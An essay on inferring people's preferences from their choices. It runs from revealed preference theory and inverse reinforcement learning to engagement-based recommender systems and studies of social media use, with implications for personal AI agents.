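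Sen also imagined someone who accepts tea at a distant acquaintance's home, but would leave if the host offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The guest learns something about the host from the extra option. Ben's choices could have a similar explanation. If the booking site lists coaches only when engineering works might disrupt the trains, Ben has a good reason to fly when he sees a coach listed.

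Commitments cause a different problem, which Sen raised in *Rational Fools* (1977). People sometimes choose an option they expect will leave them worse off, because they made a promise or think they owe it to someone. A woman who buys all her books at full price from the shop on her street may be doing it to support the owner. An agent that infers she doesn't care about prices will overpay when it buys other things for her.

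In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*, Hausman defines a preference as a person's comparison of the options based on everything she considers relevant. This definition makes the customer's loyalty part of her preference, so the disagreement with Sen is partly about what "preference" means. Under either definition, the agent needs to account for her loyalty. Her purchases would be the same as those of someone who simply loved the shop, but if the shop gets a new owner, she may no longer have a reason to pay full price.

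Daniel Hausman objects to revealed preference because choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. In his example, Romeo finds Juliet drugged in the tomb, thinks she is dead and takes poison, when he could have waited for her to wake up. An observer who looked only at Romeo's actual options and his choice would conclude that he preferred death to a life with Juliet. But Romeo thought he was choosing between death and a life without her. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) called the notion of revealed preference unclear and wanted economists to abandon it.

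Less tragic cases are common. Beck retells one from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado cream. If software recorded that Sam likes wasabi, it would predict his next meal badly. It also couldn't infer his beliefs from his choices alone, because each choice depends on both what he likes and what he thinks is on the spoon, and the software would need to know one to infer the other.

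A person may also have no belief about an option because she never noticed it. Suppose the traveller books the second flight on the first page of results, and the sleeper is on page two. She rejected the other flights on page one, or at least those she read, but she did not reject the sleeper. Search engine users click the top results more often even when better ones are further down. Researchers measured this with eye-tracking studies, which led to rankings that allow for it. In *Enhanced Choice Experiments*, Caplin and Dean (2010) gave people an incentive to make provisional choices while they were still deciding, which made part of the search visible. An ordinary purchase log records only the final choice. A screen recording also shows the options that appeared, but not which ones she read.

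### What Thoma's defence protects

Thoma (2020, *In defence of revealed preference theory*) agrees that economists can't leave out mental states altogether, but argues that they need them only to describe the options. On this approach, Romeo chose between dying and living without Juliet, and Sam chose to eat something he took for avocado cream. Once economists describe the options as the person saw them, preferences can still be nothing more than patterns in the person's choices. Thoma calls this view a limited mentalism, and argues that it leaves the usual methods and the reasons for using them intact.

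The same move resolves the case of Sen's guest, since taking the last apple and taking one of two become separate options. Beck discusses Thoma's example of an agent who drinks coffee one day for the taste and tea the next to stay calm for an important meeting. To give this person a consistent ranking, the economist has to split the options into coffee on a relaxed day, tea before a meeting, and so on. But if she splits them finely enough, no option ever comes up twice, so no behaviour could violate the weak axiom or help predict the next choice. To avoid this, someone has to judge which differences matter to the person.

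Thoma's defence works well for forecasting. An economist who wants to know how many people will switch from planes to trains if rail fares fall by a tenth can treat a preference as a pattern of choice, without waiting for psychologists to agree on how people decide. Thoma counts this as an advantage of the approach, and adds that it applies to people who decide in very different ways. Beck replies that economists could have both advantages and still regard preferences as mental states, if they defined those states by their causes and effects. He also presses the objection that a pattern of choices can't explain the choices that make it up. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that bringing many choices under one pattern can explain them without identifying their causes.

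None of this was meant to justify deciding for someone. Beck points out that an economist who holds the behavioural view at work can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean that she values it more. A person who instructs an agent uses "prefer" in the same sense. She wants the agent to act on what she values, so it matters to her whether her past choices were good evidence of that.

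### A man who opens a gambling app every night

Inverse reinforcement learning is computer science's version of revealed preference. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and learns to act so that the total score is high. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program observes someone's behaviour and estimates the reward function that would explain it. This is more ambitious than imitation, because a program that has inferred that a driver wants to get home quickly and safely can plan a route on unfamiliar roads, where copying her steering would not help.

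To do this, a program has to assume something about how well people pursue their goals. Many methods assume that a person usually does what is best for her and otherwise makes random slips:

P(action) ∝ exp(value of the action)

Suppose a man can open a gambling app each night or leave it alone. If opening it is worth 2.2 units more to him than leaving it, the formula predicts that he will open it on nine nights out of ten, and if it is worth 2.2 units less, on one night in ten. A program that starts by treating these two hypotheses as equally likely multiplies the odds that he wants to gamble by nine each time he opens the app. After he opens it seven nights in a row, the odds are almost five million to one.

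The program doesn't allow for the possibility that he hates gambling and does it anyway. Suppose an impulsive man who wants to stop also opens the app on nine nights out of ten. What the program observes each night is as likely for him as for the man who enjoys gambling, so the odds between them never change. Like the news app with the nephew's clicks, the first program counted one habit as seven separate pieces of evidence.

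Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem is far more general. They call a person's behaviour in every possible situation his policy, and the method by which he turns his goals into a policy his planner. The planner includes all of his intelligence, impulses and biases. If R is his reward function, p his planner and π his policy, then

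p(R) = π

The program observes π and has to work out both p and R. Similarly, someone who knows only that two numbers multiply to 12 can't tell whether they are 3 and 4, 2 and 6, or −3 and −4.

Suppose the man's policy is to open the app every night. The table lists five pairs that produce this policy. The first two are the explanations most people would think of, and the other three come from the proof.

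| What he wants | How he pursues it | What a loyal agent might do |
|---|---|---|
| To gamble | Rationally | Find him better odds |
| To stop gambling | On impulse, once he has the phone in his hand | Block the app |
| Nothing at all | He does the same things whatever his goals are | It makes no difference |
| To do exactly what he does | He always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Leave him alone |
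| To avoid everything he does | He always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Stop him, whatever he is doing |

The last three pairs fit his behaviour perfectly, but they are absurd, which is why Armstrong and Mindermann call such pairs degenerate. In the fourth, the reward function gives 1 point to whatever he does in a situation and 0 to anything else. He always takes the action worth 1 point, so he opens the app. In the fifth, opening the app scores −1 and leaving it alone scores 0. He always picks the lowest score, so he opens it. Any pair that fits a person's behaviour still fits if both the goals and the planner are reversed.

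More logs can't help the program choose between these pairs, because the proof already assumes it can perfectly predict what the man would do in any situation, including those that have never come up. Suppose he looks up how to block gambling sites at nine every morning. This is probably evidence that he wants to stop, but a man who loves gambling at night and reading about blocking software in the morning would do the same. To favour the first explanation, an observer has to make an assumption, such as that people's calm choices are closer to what they want than the choices they make late at night on their phones.

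A cautious agent can't avoid this problem by hedging. Suppose it can block the app or leave it open, and the right decision is worth +1 to the man and the wrong one −1. If it always blocks the app and he wants to gamble, he gets −1 instead of +1, a shortfall of two points. Tossing a coin gives him 0 on average, whatever he wants, a shortfall of one point. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem by Everitt and colleagues showing that, whatever an agent does, there is some reward function for which its shortfall is at least half of the largest possible.

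Other sciences also have rival theories that fit all the data, and this rarely troubles scientists. The blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, which discusses Armstrong and Mindermann's result, uses general relativity to explain why. If another theory made exactly the same predictions, a physicist could use either. With preferences the difference matters, because two explanations that predict the same night at the gambling app can imply opposite ways of helping the person.

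### Why simplicity does not help

When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often choose the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Surprisingly, the proof shows that this rule does not eliminate the theory that a man wants the opposite of everything he does.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that can write something out. Any pair that fits the man's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so no pair can be much simpler than his policy. The programs for the degenerate pairs are barely longer than the one for his policy. If he wants nothing, the program is his policy plus an instruction to ignore his goals, and if he wants to do exactly what he does, it is his policy plus a few lines that score each action and pick the highest. Negating both parts of any pair adds only a couple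 of minus signs.

A believable account of him is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each of his biases is and when it operates, and his policy doesn't supply those details. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to influence a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how much it affected each person.

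They offer this last step as a conjecture and support it with evidence that people disagree about what counts as rational. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. When psychologists argued for one answer to a famous puzzle about gambles, some participants changed their minds about which answer was rational. If judgements of rationality vary with culture and can change in response to argument, they can't simply follow from the behaviour.

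The measure also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation of the man is a single character and all the others are very long. The result therefore applies only to "reasonable" languages, in which simple operations such as changing a sign take little code. Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity still doesn't identify the sensible explanation when it counts a program's running time as well as its length. Someone might still find a better measure, but it would have to include an assumption about what sensible people are like, which the razor was supposed to make unnecessary.

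If people can hold false beliefs, even more goals could explain what they do. The man might dislike gambling but want to pay off his debts and believe that the next bet will let him. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) let goals and beliefs vary together and proved that an observer can interpret any system as pursuing some goal, though the interpretation may be trivial. Usually several interpretations fit. McGregor and colleagues regard this as a strength of their theory, which concerns how an observer may describe a system, but it is a drawback for someone whose agent is about to act on one of those descriptions.

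### Assuming something about human error

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think inferring preferences is hopeless. People do it all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions they did not get from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few modest ones will be enough.

Researchers have tried building specific human failings, such as giving too much weight to the present, into their models. Suppose that gambling tonight gives the man 10 units of pleasure but causes him 15 units of misery tomorrow, and that he counts anything in the future at half its value. At eleven at night, opening the app is worth 10 − 0.5 × 15 = 2.5, so he opens it. At nine in the morning, both the pleasure and the misery are in the future, so the same evening is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 15 = −2.5, and he looks for a way to block the app. One set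 of goals now explains both the gambling and the search for blocking software. If the extra weight he gives to the present is a mistake, the calculation also implies that blocking the app is better for him.

That proviso is controversial. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, a critique of behavioural economics, objects to the idea that an observer can recover someone's true preferences by correcting for errors. This assumes that each person has an inner rational agent with stable preferences that psychology distorts. A man who likes gambling at night and regrets it in the morning may just have preferences that depend on the time of day. Most people would treat his morning preference as the true one. They might be less sure about a woman who plans every morning to work late and goes out with her friends every evening.

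Another approach is to learn people's errors from data. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) reviews attempts to predict which of two gambles people will take. In a 2015 competition with training data from only 90 pairs of gambles, models by psychologists and economists tended to beat standard machine learning. Later researchers collected choices on more than 10,000 pairs, and a neural network trained on them with no built-in theory predicted better than every existing psychological theory. A mixture of the classic theories matched the network with far less data.

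These studies concern prediction, but varied data can also help separate what a person wants from how he judges the odds. Suppose the man pays £2 for a 1% chance of winning £100, when the ticket is worth £1 on average. He may value a £100 win as much as most people value £200, or he may treat a 1% chance as if it were 2%. Either would make the ticket worth £2 to him, so seeing him buy more of the same tickets would not show which is right. A different bet could help, such as a 50% chance of £100. He should pay up to £100 for that bet if the prize is worth twice as much to him, but no more than about £50 if he exaggerates only small chances.

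This works because the observer assumes that the value of a prize and the weight of a probability are separate and carry over from one bet to another. Even then, the observer does not know whether someone who exaggerates a small chance is making an error or has a taste for long shots. The blog post *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* warns that a model can predict well while being wrong about the hidden quantity it is supposed to estimate. It recommends checking whether the estimate leads to good predictions in many situations, including some unlike those used for training. That is good advice for a personal agent, but the agent observes only the situations that arise in its principal's life.

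Seeing how someone reaches a decision could also help show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker game in which Alice holds two kings, and the cards on the table give her a full house. Only a pair of tens would beat her, but Bob has been playing as if he had one. Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, have concluded from his confidence that he holds the tens, and want to flatter him by letting him win. An observer can't tell which from this one call. If Alice were a program, the observer could read her code and see whether she estimates her chances from the cards and calls when she is likely to win, or estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when she is likely to lose.

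Even then, the observer would have to be sure that the part of the code labelled "chance of winning" really computes that, and a human brain has no such labels. In practice, one would look at how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards, or ask her. For the purposes of the proof, her answer is also behaviour, and it becomes evidence about her wishes once the observer assumes that people usually mean what they say. This assumption is mild, and almost everyone relies on it. But a company that builds an agent has to build some assumptions of this kind into it, and they will affect what the agent does for people who have never heard of them.

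### The smart pantry

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) describes a hypothetical smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. It always reorders milk, and it sends samples of new foods that the owner turns out to like. But the owner can't resist Doritos, and used to limit himself by buying only a few small bags. The pantry detects that the bags are soon empty and orders larger ones. The owner then eats far more Doritos than he wants to, even though every prediction the pantry made about his eating was correct.

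To avoid this, the pantry would have to solve the inversion problem, which means working backwards from behaviour to a state of mind. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare the task with sonar. A submarine's crew can measure how long a sound takes to return, but to convert that time into a distance they also need to know how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound in water. Taking more measurements would not give them that knowledge. Inferring a state of mind from behaviour would similarly require psychology, which is much less exact than physics.

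The best evidence that the problem is real is an audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, which the paper describes. In the United States, the news feed algorithm ranked posts by Black friends lower than posts by white friends for white users, and ranked posts by white friends lower for Black users. In India, it ranked posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users. The differences remained after the researchers accounted for users' interest in the posts, and users said they valued posts from both groups of friends about equally.

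The researchers suspect that people scroll through a feed almost automatically, and that biases affect their clicks more than their considered answers. Facebook's friend suggestions, which people treat more deliberately, did not show the same pattern. In a laboratory experiment with a simplified recommender, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. Both results fit this explanation, though the two Facebook systems probably differ in other ways too.

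The same thing can happen when software learns to do someone's job. An algorithm that reads X-rays usually learns from radiologists' diagnoses, and some studies suggest that their errors are as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift. The algorithm then learns from their tired mistakes as well as their expertise. Kleinberg and Mullainathan knew of no such system that allowed for fatigue, and most of these systems don't record how long the radiologist had been working. A personal agent that uses its principal's old replies to learn how to answer email has the same problem if she wrote half of them when she was tired.

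The paper suggests a partial remedy, which is to compare behaviours that need different amounts of thought. Clicking on an article is more automatic than reading it to the end or writing a comment. If people often click on something but rarely finish it, the clicks are probably poor evidence of what they like. But even the most thoughtful behaviour in the data may be somewhat biased, and correcting for the remaining bias takes a mathematical model of how it shrinks as people think harder. The paper says such models are mostly lacking.

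Kleinberg and Mullainathan also propose asking a few people what they want and applying their answers to similar people. A survey might find that fifty-year-olds deeply regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week, while eighteen-year-old athletes regret it less. The pantry would then have the right food more often, but a fifty-year-old who loves Doritos and doesn't regret eating them would still get the typical diet for her age group.

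Kleinberg and Mullainathan's most practical advice is to admit uncertainty. A pantry that restocks the vegetables but doesn't assume either way whether the owner wants more Doritos is already better than one that treats every empty packet as a request. It could keep the order to a few small bags until the owner asks for more. Kleinberg and Mullainathan explicitly define preferences as what people would choose if they deliberated more, and they doubt that anyone can ever measure true preferences. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, that definition is a normative assumption. It is reasonable for snacks, and the man with the gambling app would probably accept it on most mornings.

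### When the agent misreads the menu

An agent that knows a person's ranking of the options perfectly can still choose badly if it misunderstands which options are available. Kops and Tsakas (2026) analyse this case in *Choice via AI* using revealed preference theory. In their opening example, someone asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation. The agent interprets "economics" too broadly and recommends an article from a political science journal.

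In this model, the agent interprets the real menu S as a menu I(S) and picks its favourite option from I(S). The agent may overlook real options or add some that don't exist. The only basic requirement is that if one menu contains another, the agent's version of the first contains its version of the second. For example, an agent that is confused about both economics and social science must still treat economics as part of social science.

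One of their examples shows how misleading the results can be. In the traveller's terms, she and her agent both rank the train first, the flight second and the coach third. But the agent misreads "train" as "flight", "flight" as "coach" and "coach" as "train".

| What she offers | What the agent understands | What it picks |
|---|---|---|
| Train, flight | Flight, coach | Flight |
| Flight, coach | Coach, train | Train |
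| Train, coach | Flight, train | Train |
| Train, flight, coach | Flight, coach, train | Train |

When the choice is between a train and a flight, the agent picks the flight, so the user might think it has her preferences wrong. When the choice is between a flight and a coach, it picks a train, which isn't available. When all three are available, it picks correctly, and she would not notice a problem. Responding to the first mistake by telling the agent again how much she likes trains will change nothing, because it already has that preference right.

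Kops and Tsakas work out what she can learn from the agent's picks. Suppose it picks y from a small menu and x from a larger one that includes everything on the small one. It must have thought y was available on the small menu, and therefore on the larger one too, so it does rank x above y. These comparisons can be chained together, but in general they don't determine the whole ranking. Every recommendation could therefore suit her even though the agent's ranking differs from hers, and the difference might only appear on a menu she hasn't tried.

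If the agent never takes one menu to be part of another when it isn't, its picks determine both its ranking and its misreadings. The only errors left are consistent mix-ups of names, as in the example. An agent that also reads every menu correctly will satisfy Samuelson's weak axiom. But if an observer knows only that the agent always picks options that are really available, she can infer nothing about its ranking from its picks, because she can't be sure which of the available options it considered.

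The model is entirely theoretical, and it assumes that the user can see what the agent would pick from every possible menu. Three options make seven possible menus, counting those with a single item, but ten make 1,023, and a search for a flight to Edinburgh can easily return more than ten results. In practice, the user will see a handful of bookings a month and have to guess the agent's preferences from those, much as it guesses hers.

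## Engagement as a measure of what users want

Personal agents are new, but recommender systems have for years been used to guess what people want from what they do. These systems select or rank items for a user, usually by predicting how the user will respond. Recommendations reportedly drive over 70% of watch time on YouTube (Neidhardt, 2026, *Beyond Personalization*). The behaviour these systems rely on is mostly engagement, meaning measured use of a service, such as clicks, likes, shares and time spent.

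### How predicted clicks become a ranking

When someone opens a social media app, the system gathers a pool of candidate posts and predicts, for each post, how likely the user is to take certain actions. In April 2023 Twitter's system made ten such predictions, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They included the chance that the user would reply, retweet or stay on the tweet for at least two minutes. A typical system then multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their scores:

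score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + …

Suppose an app gives a like a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a two-minute stay 5, and has two posts to rank.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(two-minute stay) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photograph | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| An insult aimed at a politician | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.05 |

The insult ranks first, but the photograph would rank first, by 0.33 to 0.20, if all three actions had a weight of 1. The predictions are the same in both cases, so even if they are perfectly accurate, the order depends on somebody's view of how much a reply matters compared with a like.

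Platforms often settle such questions with an A/B test, in which they show two versions to two random groups of users and compare the groups' behaviour. If they keep whichever version produces more engagement, they are treating engagement as evidence of what users want. This is the revealed preference assumption again, applied to people who are often tired and paying little attention.

### A user with two systems

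Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, worked out what happens when this assumption is false in one particular way. Their user has an impulsive system, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective system, which thinks ahead. They call these system 1 and system 2. The user sees one item after another, and four quantities determine how long she stays and what she gets out of it:

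- p is the probability that an item catches the impulsive system. If it does, she goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective system still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- v is the average value of an item to the reflective system while it still wants more.
- W is what she would get from spending the same time on something else.

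If an item doesn't catch the impulsive system, the reflective system decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to open the app, taking into account that the impulsive system may keep the user there longer than intended. A user who wants five minutes of news but expects to lose an hour may not open it.

The expected length of a session follows from two small equations. Let L be the expected number of items she sees up to the point where the reflective system has had enough. She sees at least one, and with probability q she is then back where she started, so L = 1 + qL, which gives L = 1/(1 − q). After that, she stays only as long as the impulsive system keeps her there. Let M be the expected number of these unwanted items. With probability p she sees one more and faces the same risk again, so M = p(1 + M), which gives M = p/(1 − p). The expected session length T is the sum:

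T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Each wanted item gives her v but costs her W, the value of whatever else she could have been doing. Each unwanted item only costs her W. Her expected utility S is therefore:

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If S is negative, she stays away and both numbers are zero. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, she wants ten items on average and gains one unit from each.

| p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Utility |
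|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 19 | 0 (29 if she came) | 0 (−9 if she came) |

When the platform raises p from 0.5 to 0.9, her sessions get 73% longer and she loses eight-ninths of the benefit. At p = 0.95, visiting would leave her worse off than staying away, so she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can vary only p, the value that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero utility. Their formula for that value gives p = 10/11 here, which matches the fourth row.

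Another of their theorems provides a second check. When p equals q and v is exactly twice W, a user's expected utility is the same however long the session lasts. With p and q both at 0.9, a session of 19 items contains ten wanted ones and nine unwanted ones on average, and a session of three contains two and one. Her net utility is one unit in both cases, as in the third row.

If the platform surveyed these users after every session, it would find them no less satisfied after long sessions than after short ones, and might conclude that session length was harmless. But the same users would have got nine units instead of one if the platform had left p at 0.5. To detect that loss, the platform would have to compare users under different versions of the feed, because comparing one user's long and short evenings would not reveal it.

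### Why a well-meaning platform makes the same mistake

Selling advertising gives a company a reason to want long sessions, but Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately leave profit out of their model. Their platform aims only to make its users better off, but it can observe T and not S. If no item ever appealed to the impulsive system, people would generally stay longer because they were getting more out of the platform, which could then reasonably aim for longer sessions.

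Suppose the platform starts from p = 0.5 and q = 0.9 and tests two changes. One uses more cliffhangers, which raises p to 0.9. The other finds subjects that hold the user's interest for longer, which raises q to about 0.944. Both changes lengthen the average session from 11 items to 19, but the cliffhangers lower the user's utility to 1, while the better subjects raise it to 17.

More detailed records of session length would not necessarily help either, because swapping p and q in the model leaves the whole pattern of long and short sessions unchanged. If items have a value of 6 and W is 1 as before, a user with q = 0.9 and p = 0.5 sees 11 items on average, wants ten of them, and gets 49 units. A user with q = 0.5 and p = 0.9 also sees 11 on average, but wants only two of them and gets 1 unit. This is a small version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, in which opposite explanations fit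 the same behaviour.

The same mistake can occur without a platform. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a browser plugin that re-ranked the feed on the user's behalf would also have to favour whatever she engages with, if it had only her activity to go on. The same is true of a personal agent that filters her news using her click history, even though it is meant to serve her. And if the agent's maker judges it by how often she taps "approve", some of those taps will also come from the impulsive system.

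Looking at other behaviour can help. Suppose half of 100 users have a better use for their time, worth 1.2 per item instead of 1. At p = 0.5 everyone comes, and together they see 1,100 items. At p = 0.9 the busier half would lose more from a visit than they gained, so they leave, and the other 50 together see 950 items. The average session has risen from 11 items to 19, but total use has fallen. A platform has a better chance of noticing the problem if it counts the people who no longer come.

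The platform could also insert a break into the feed. A user who still wants more will continue after the break, while a user kept there only by the impulsive system gets a chance to leave. If many people leave as soon as a break appears, p was probably high. To draw this conclusion, the platform has to assume how breaks affect people, because it can't learn that from its logs.

All of this is theoretical. The model assumes that every item is drawn from the same pool, that the user doesn't develop habits, and that she can estimate fairly accurately what a visit will be worth to her. If she instead always expected to spend only ten minutes, she might keep coming back at p = 0.95, and her sessions would look like a great success.

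### When engagement and utility rise together

In the model, engagement can also be a good sign. If a platform improves its items, so that v and q go up and p stays at zero, sessions get longer and users get more out of them.

Often, though, the same feature that makes an item gripping also makes it good. Suppose v rises steadily from 2 to 3 as p goes from 0 to 1, with q = 0.9 and W = 1 as before. Adding suspense now raises the user's utility at first, from 10 to a peak of almost 15 when p is about 0.68 and the average session is 12 items. After that, the extra unwanted items reduce her utility by more than the better quality adds, and it falls to zero at about p = 0.95, when the average session is between 29 and 30 items. A platform that increased suspense as long as sessions kept getting longer would go far past the point that was best for her.

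Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content differs from the content that is best for the user only if it has a higher p, or a higher q and a lower v. The second case can arise even when the user has perfect self-control. Suppose a man wants to fix a dripping tap, and no video ever triggers his impulsive system. If the videos are short and clear, with v = 3 and q = 0.5, he watches two and gains four units. If they are a drawn-out series, with v = 1.2 and q = 0.9, he watches ten and gains two units, even though he chose each one because it was slightly better than doing something else.

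They also prove, conversely, that maximising engagement gives users nearly the best result available if no item has much pull on the impulsive system and all items are about equally valuable. They compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling, and content with a strong impulsive pull to potato chips. A language course may be fairly close to the first kind.

The design of the app matters as well as the content. In a version of the model where users choose from several thumbnails, each thumbnail is another chance to trigger the impulsive system. If each has a 20% chance of doing so, a screen with six has a 74% chance. Users also benefit from a wider choice when the reflective system makes it. A platform that sets the number of thumbnails to maximise engagement will tend to show more than is best for users, although Kleinberg and colleagues found a counterexample where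 it shows too few.

### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

Milli and colleagues tested how closely an engagement-based ranking matches what people say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online crowd-working site. A browser extension collected the top ten tweets Twitter had picked for each user and covered the page so that nobody saw the tweets in advance. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed, mixed the two sets, and asked users about each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

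People rated the tweets selected by Twitter's engagement-based ranking only slightly higher than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they rated Twitter's selection 0.18 standard deviations lower. Yet Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spend more time on the service with the engagement-based ranking.

The ranking favoured angry tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. It also favoured tweets hostile to the reader's political opponents, and reading the tweets it selected left people feeling worse about those opponents. These differences appeared during a single survey, so they don't show lasting changes in attitudes.

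Engagement ranking should have easily beaten a list of the latest tweets, which made no attempt to infer what users wanted. Twitter had detailed records of what each user had clicked on and lingered over, yet by users' own account its ranking did hardly better than the list. The list did partly reflect users' preferences, because they had chosen which accounts to follow, though Twitter's recommendations had influenced some of those choices.

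The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats, and rating some twenty tweets in a row is tiring. The audit also can't show that the impulsive system was responsible. An angry political tweet looks like an item with a high p and a low v, but nobody measured either. The audit establishes only that, for political tweets on Twitter in early 2023, more engagement did not mean more of what people said they wanted.

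### Self-control and phone use

Answers about individual tweets don't show whether people want to be on the app at all. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report in *Digital addiction* that many people say they spend more time on social media than they would prefer. Social media and smartphone use are also among the activities with which people most often think they have self-control problems.

People can easily complain about their phone use without wanting to change it, so the three economists ran a field experiment, first published in 2022. They paid some people to use their phones less for a while and gave others a way to limit their own future screen time. The limits reduced use, which is hard to explain if people already use their phones as much as they want to, because someone with no self-control problem has no reason to restrict herself in advance. People who had been paid kept using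 their phones less after the payments ended, which suggests that some of their use was habit.

The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—Understanding the costs of social media* (2026) reports the economists' estimate that digital addiction drives about one-third of social media use. If a third of the items in the worked example were unwanted, the user would see five unwanted items after her ten wanted ones, which would put p at about 0.83, and her utility would be 5 instead of 10. The comparison is loose because the economists' estimate concerns time and comes from a different model.

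By the same estimate, about two-thirds of social media use is unrelated to addiction. An agent that treated every long session as a relapse would therefore be wrong more often than one that ignored the problem. But a usage log doesn't record which use is due to addiction.

### Users who would pay for TikTok to disappear

A person can also use an app with full self-control and still wish it did not exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tested for this with more than 1,000 American college students in the summer of 2023.

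The researchers first asked how much money each student would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else carried on as usual. They would later draw a random offer and make it only to students whose answers implied that they would accept. Students had a reason to answer honestly, because anyone who exaggerated might miss an offer she would have liked. Next, the researchers asked how much each student would need if all the other participants at the same university had been asked to deactivate too. Finally, they asked how much students would pay, or need to be paid, for all participants at their university, including themselves, to deactivate.

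| Average for current users, over four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed if others were also asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

The first row is the usual measure of what a product is worth to its users, and it shows that both apps are valuable. The third row has the opposite sign. Suppose a student's evenings are worth 60 to her if nobody is on TikTok, 50 if everyone, including her, is on it, and 40 if she is the only one who isn't. She joins, because 50 is better than 40, and an observer concludes that TikTok gives her 10. But she is 10 worse off than if nobody used it. On these definitions, the study's averages imply that being left out costs a TikTok user about $79 over the four weeks, the sum of $55 and $24.

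A policy brief on the same experiment, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), reports that 40% of TikTok users and 76% of Instagram users gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. It also reports that 83% of students who didn't use TikTok would pay something for the others to deactivate it. These students leave no trace on the platform, so a system that learns from engagement has no record of the people who may mind TikTok most.

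Bursztyn and colleagues stress that fully rational people with good self-control can end up in such a trap. An agent that protected the student from her impulses would therefore not help her, and one that learned of her wish and deleted the app for her alone would leave her $55 worse off on average. She wants other people to stop too, and an agent that controls one phone cannot make that happen.

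The size of the effect is uncertain. Only 57% of those who started the TikTok survey, and 46% of those who started the Instagram survey, chose to take part in the deactivation study, and those who took part may dislike social media more than most. The researchers would carry out the mass deactivation only if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, and respondents to the Instagram survey thought the chance of this was about 45%. But students who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less, so doubt that the deactivation would happen probably didn't cause the result.

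The researchers also considered whether students disliked technology companies, or disliked seeing other people on their phones. They ran the same experiment with navigation apps, and the results were clearly positive on every measure. That counts against a general dislike of digital products. It is weaker evidence against a dislike of seeing others on their phones, because people rarely look at navigation apps during dinner.

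### Whether the reflective self is the real one

Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the reflective system's preferences as the person's actual preferences. The worked numbers depend heavily on this assumption. At p = 0.9, the user sees nine items after the reflective system would have stopped, and the model assigns them no value, even if she laughed at them. If each was worth half a unit to her, her utility would be 5.5 instead of 1. If each was worth a full unit, she would have lost nothing from the longer sessions.

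There is a good case for giving the reflective self more authority. It considers the whole evening, including what else the person could have done, while the impulsive system considers one item. It is also the self that makes agreements and would probably write an agent's instructions.

But people can be wrong about what they want, even on reflection. A woman who has planned a career in accountancy may keep opening videos about pottery, and her clicks might be the first sign that she should take a class. Earlier recommendations may also have influenced her career plan. Brown argues in *Recommended Selves* (2025) that recommendation algorithms can influence who people are. If so, what people want on reflection isn't an independent standard for judging the algorithms.

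A related objection is that people's survey answers describe who they would like to be. Someone tells a streaming service that she wants more documentaries, then watches a sitcom every night after work. If the service replaced her sitcoms with documentaries, she might cancel. It could learn more by asking her the next morning whether she is glad she watched the sitcom. If she is, her survey answer was probably aspirational. If she wishes she had gone to bed, her viewing record was a worse guide to what she wants than her survey answer.

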